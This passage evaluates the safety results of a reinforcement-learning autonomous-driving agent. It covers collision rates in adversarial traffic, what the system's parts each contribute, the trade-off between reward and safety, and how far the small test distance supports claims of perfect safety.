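The safe distances allow for a car ahead braking as hard as it can, but not for a car cutting in from the next lane, which probably accounts for many of the adversarial collisions. If all four distances are unsafe, the table permits only keeping the current speed, which is not guaranteed to be safe. In adversarial traffic with more than two lanes, the full system crashed in 13.4 per cent of episodes. Yan and colleagues also report no collisions during training in the adversarial two-lane scenario, although the trained agent crashed in 7.1 per cent of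 test episodes there.

A policy could earn more reward and still be less safe. In adversarial merging, the plain DQN earned an average reward of 98.5, compared with 94.6 for the system with the simpler safety check, but crashed almost four times as often. A policy could also avoid crashes but fail to complete its task. In ordinary traffic, the full system never crashed when exiting, but it took the exit in only 80 per cent of episodes.

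The reward machine contributed less than the rest of the system. The full system avoided collisions in 92.9 per cent of the adversarial two-lane episodes. This fell to 87.1 per cent without the reward machine and to 38.8 per cent without the set of networks that applies the safety check.

The perfect scores in ordinary traffic also cover a short distance. With several lanes, the agent drove 1,000 episodes of at most 40 seconds without a collision, at an average of 7.34 metres per second, which is at most 294 kilometres in total. By the same rule of three, this result rules out only collision rates above about one per 98 kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. The simulator also supplied the exact positions of the other cars, and the agent's top speed was 36 kilometres per hour.
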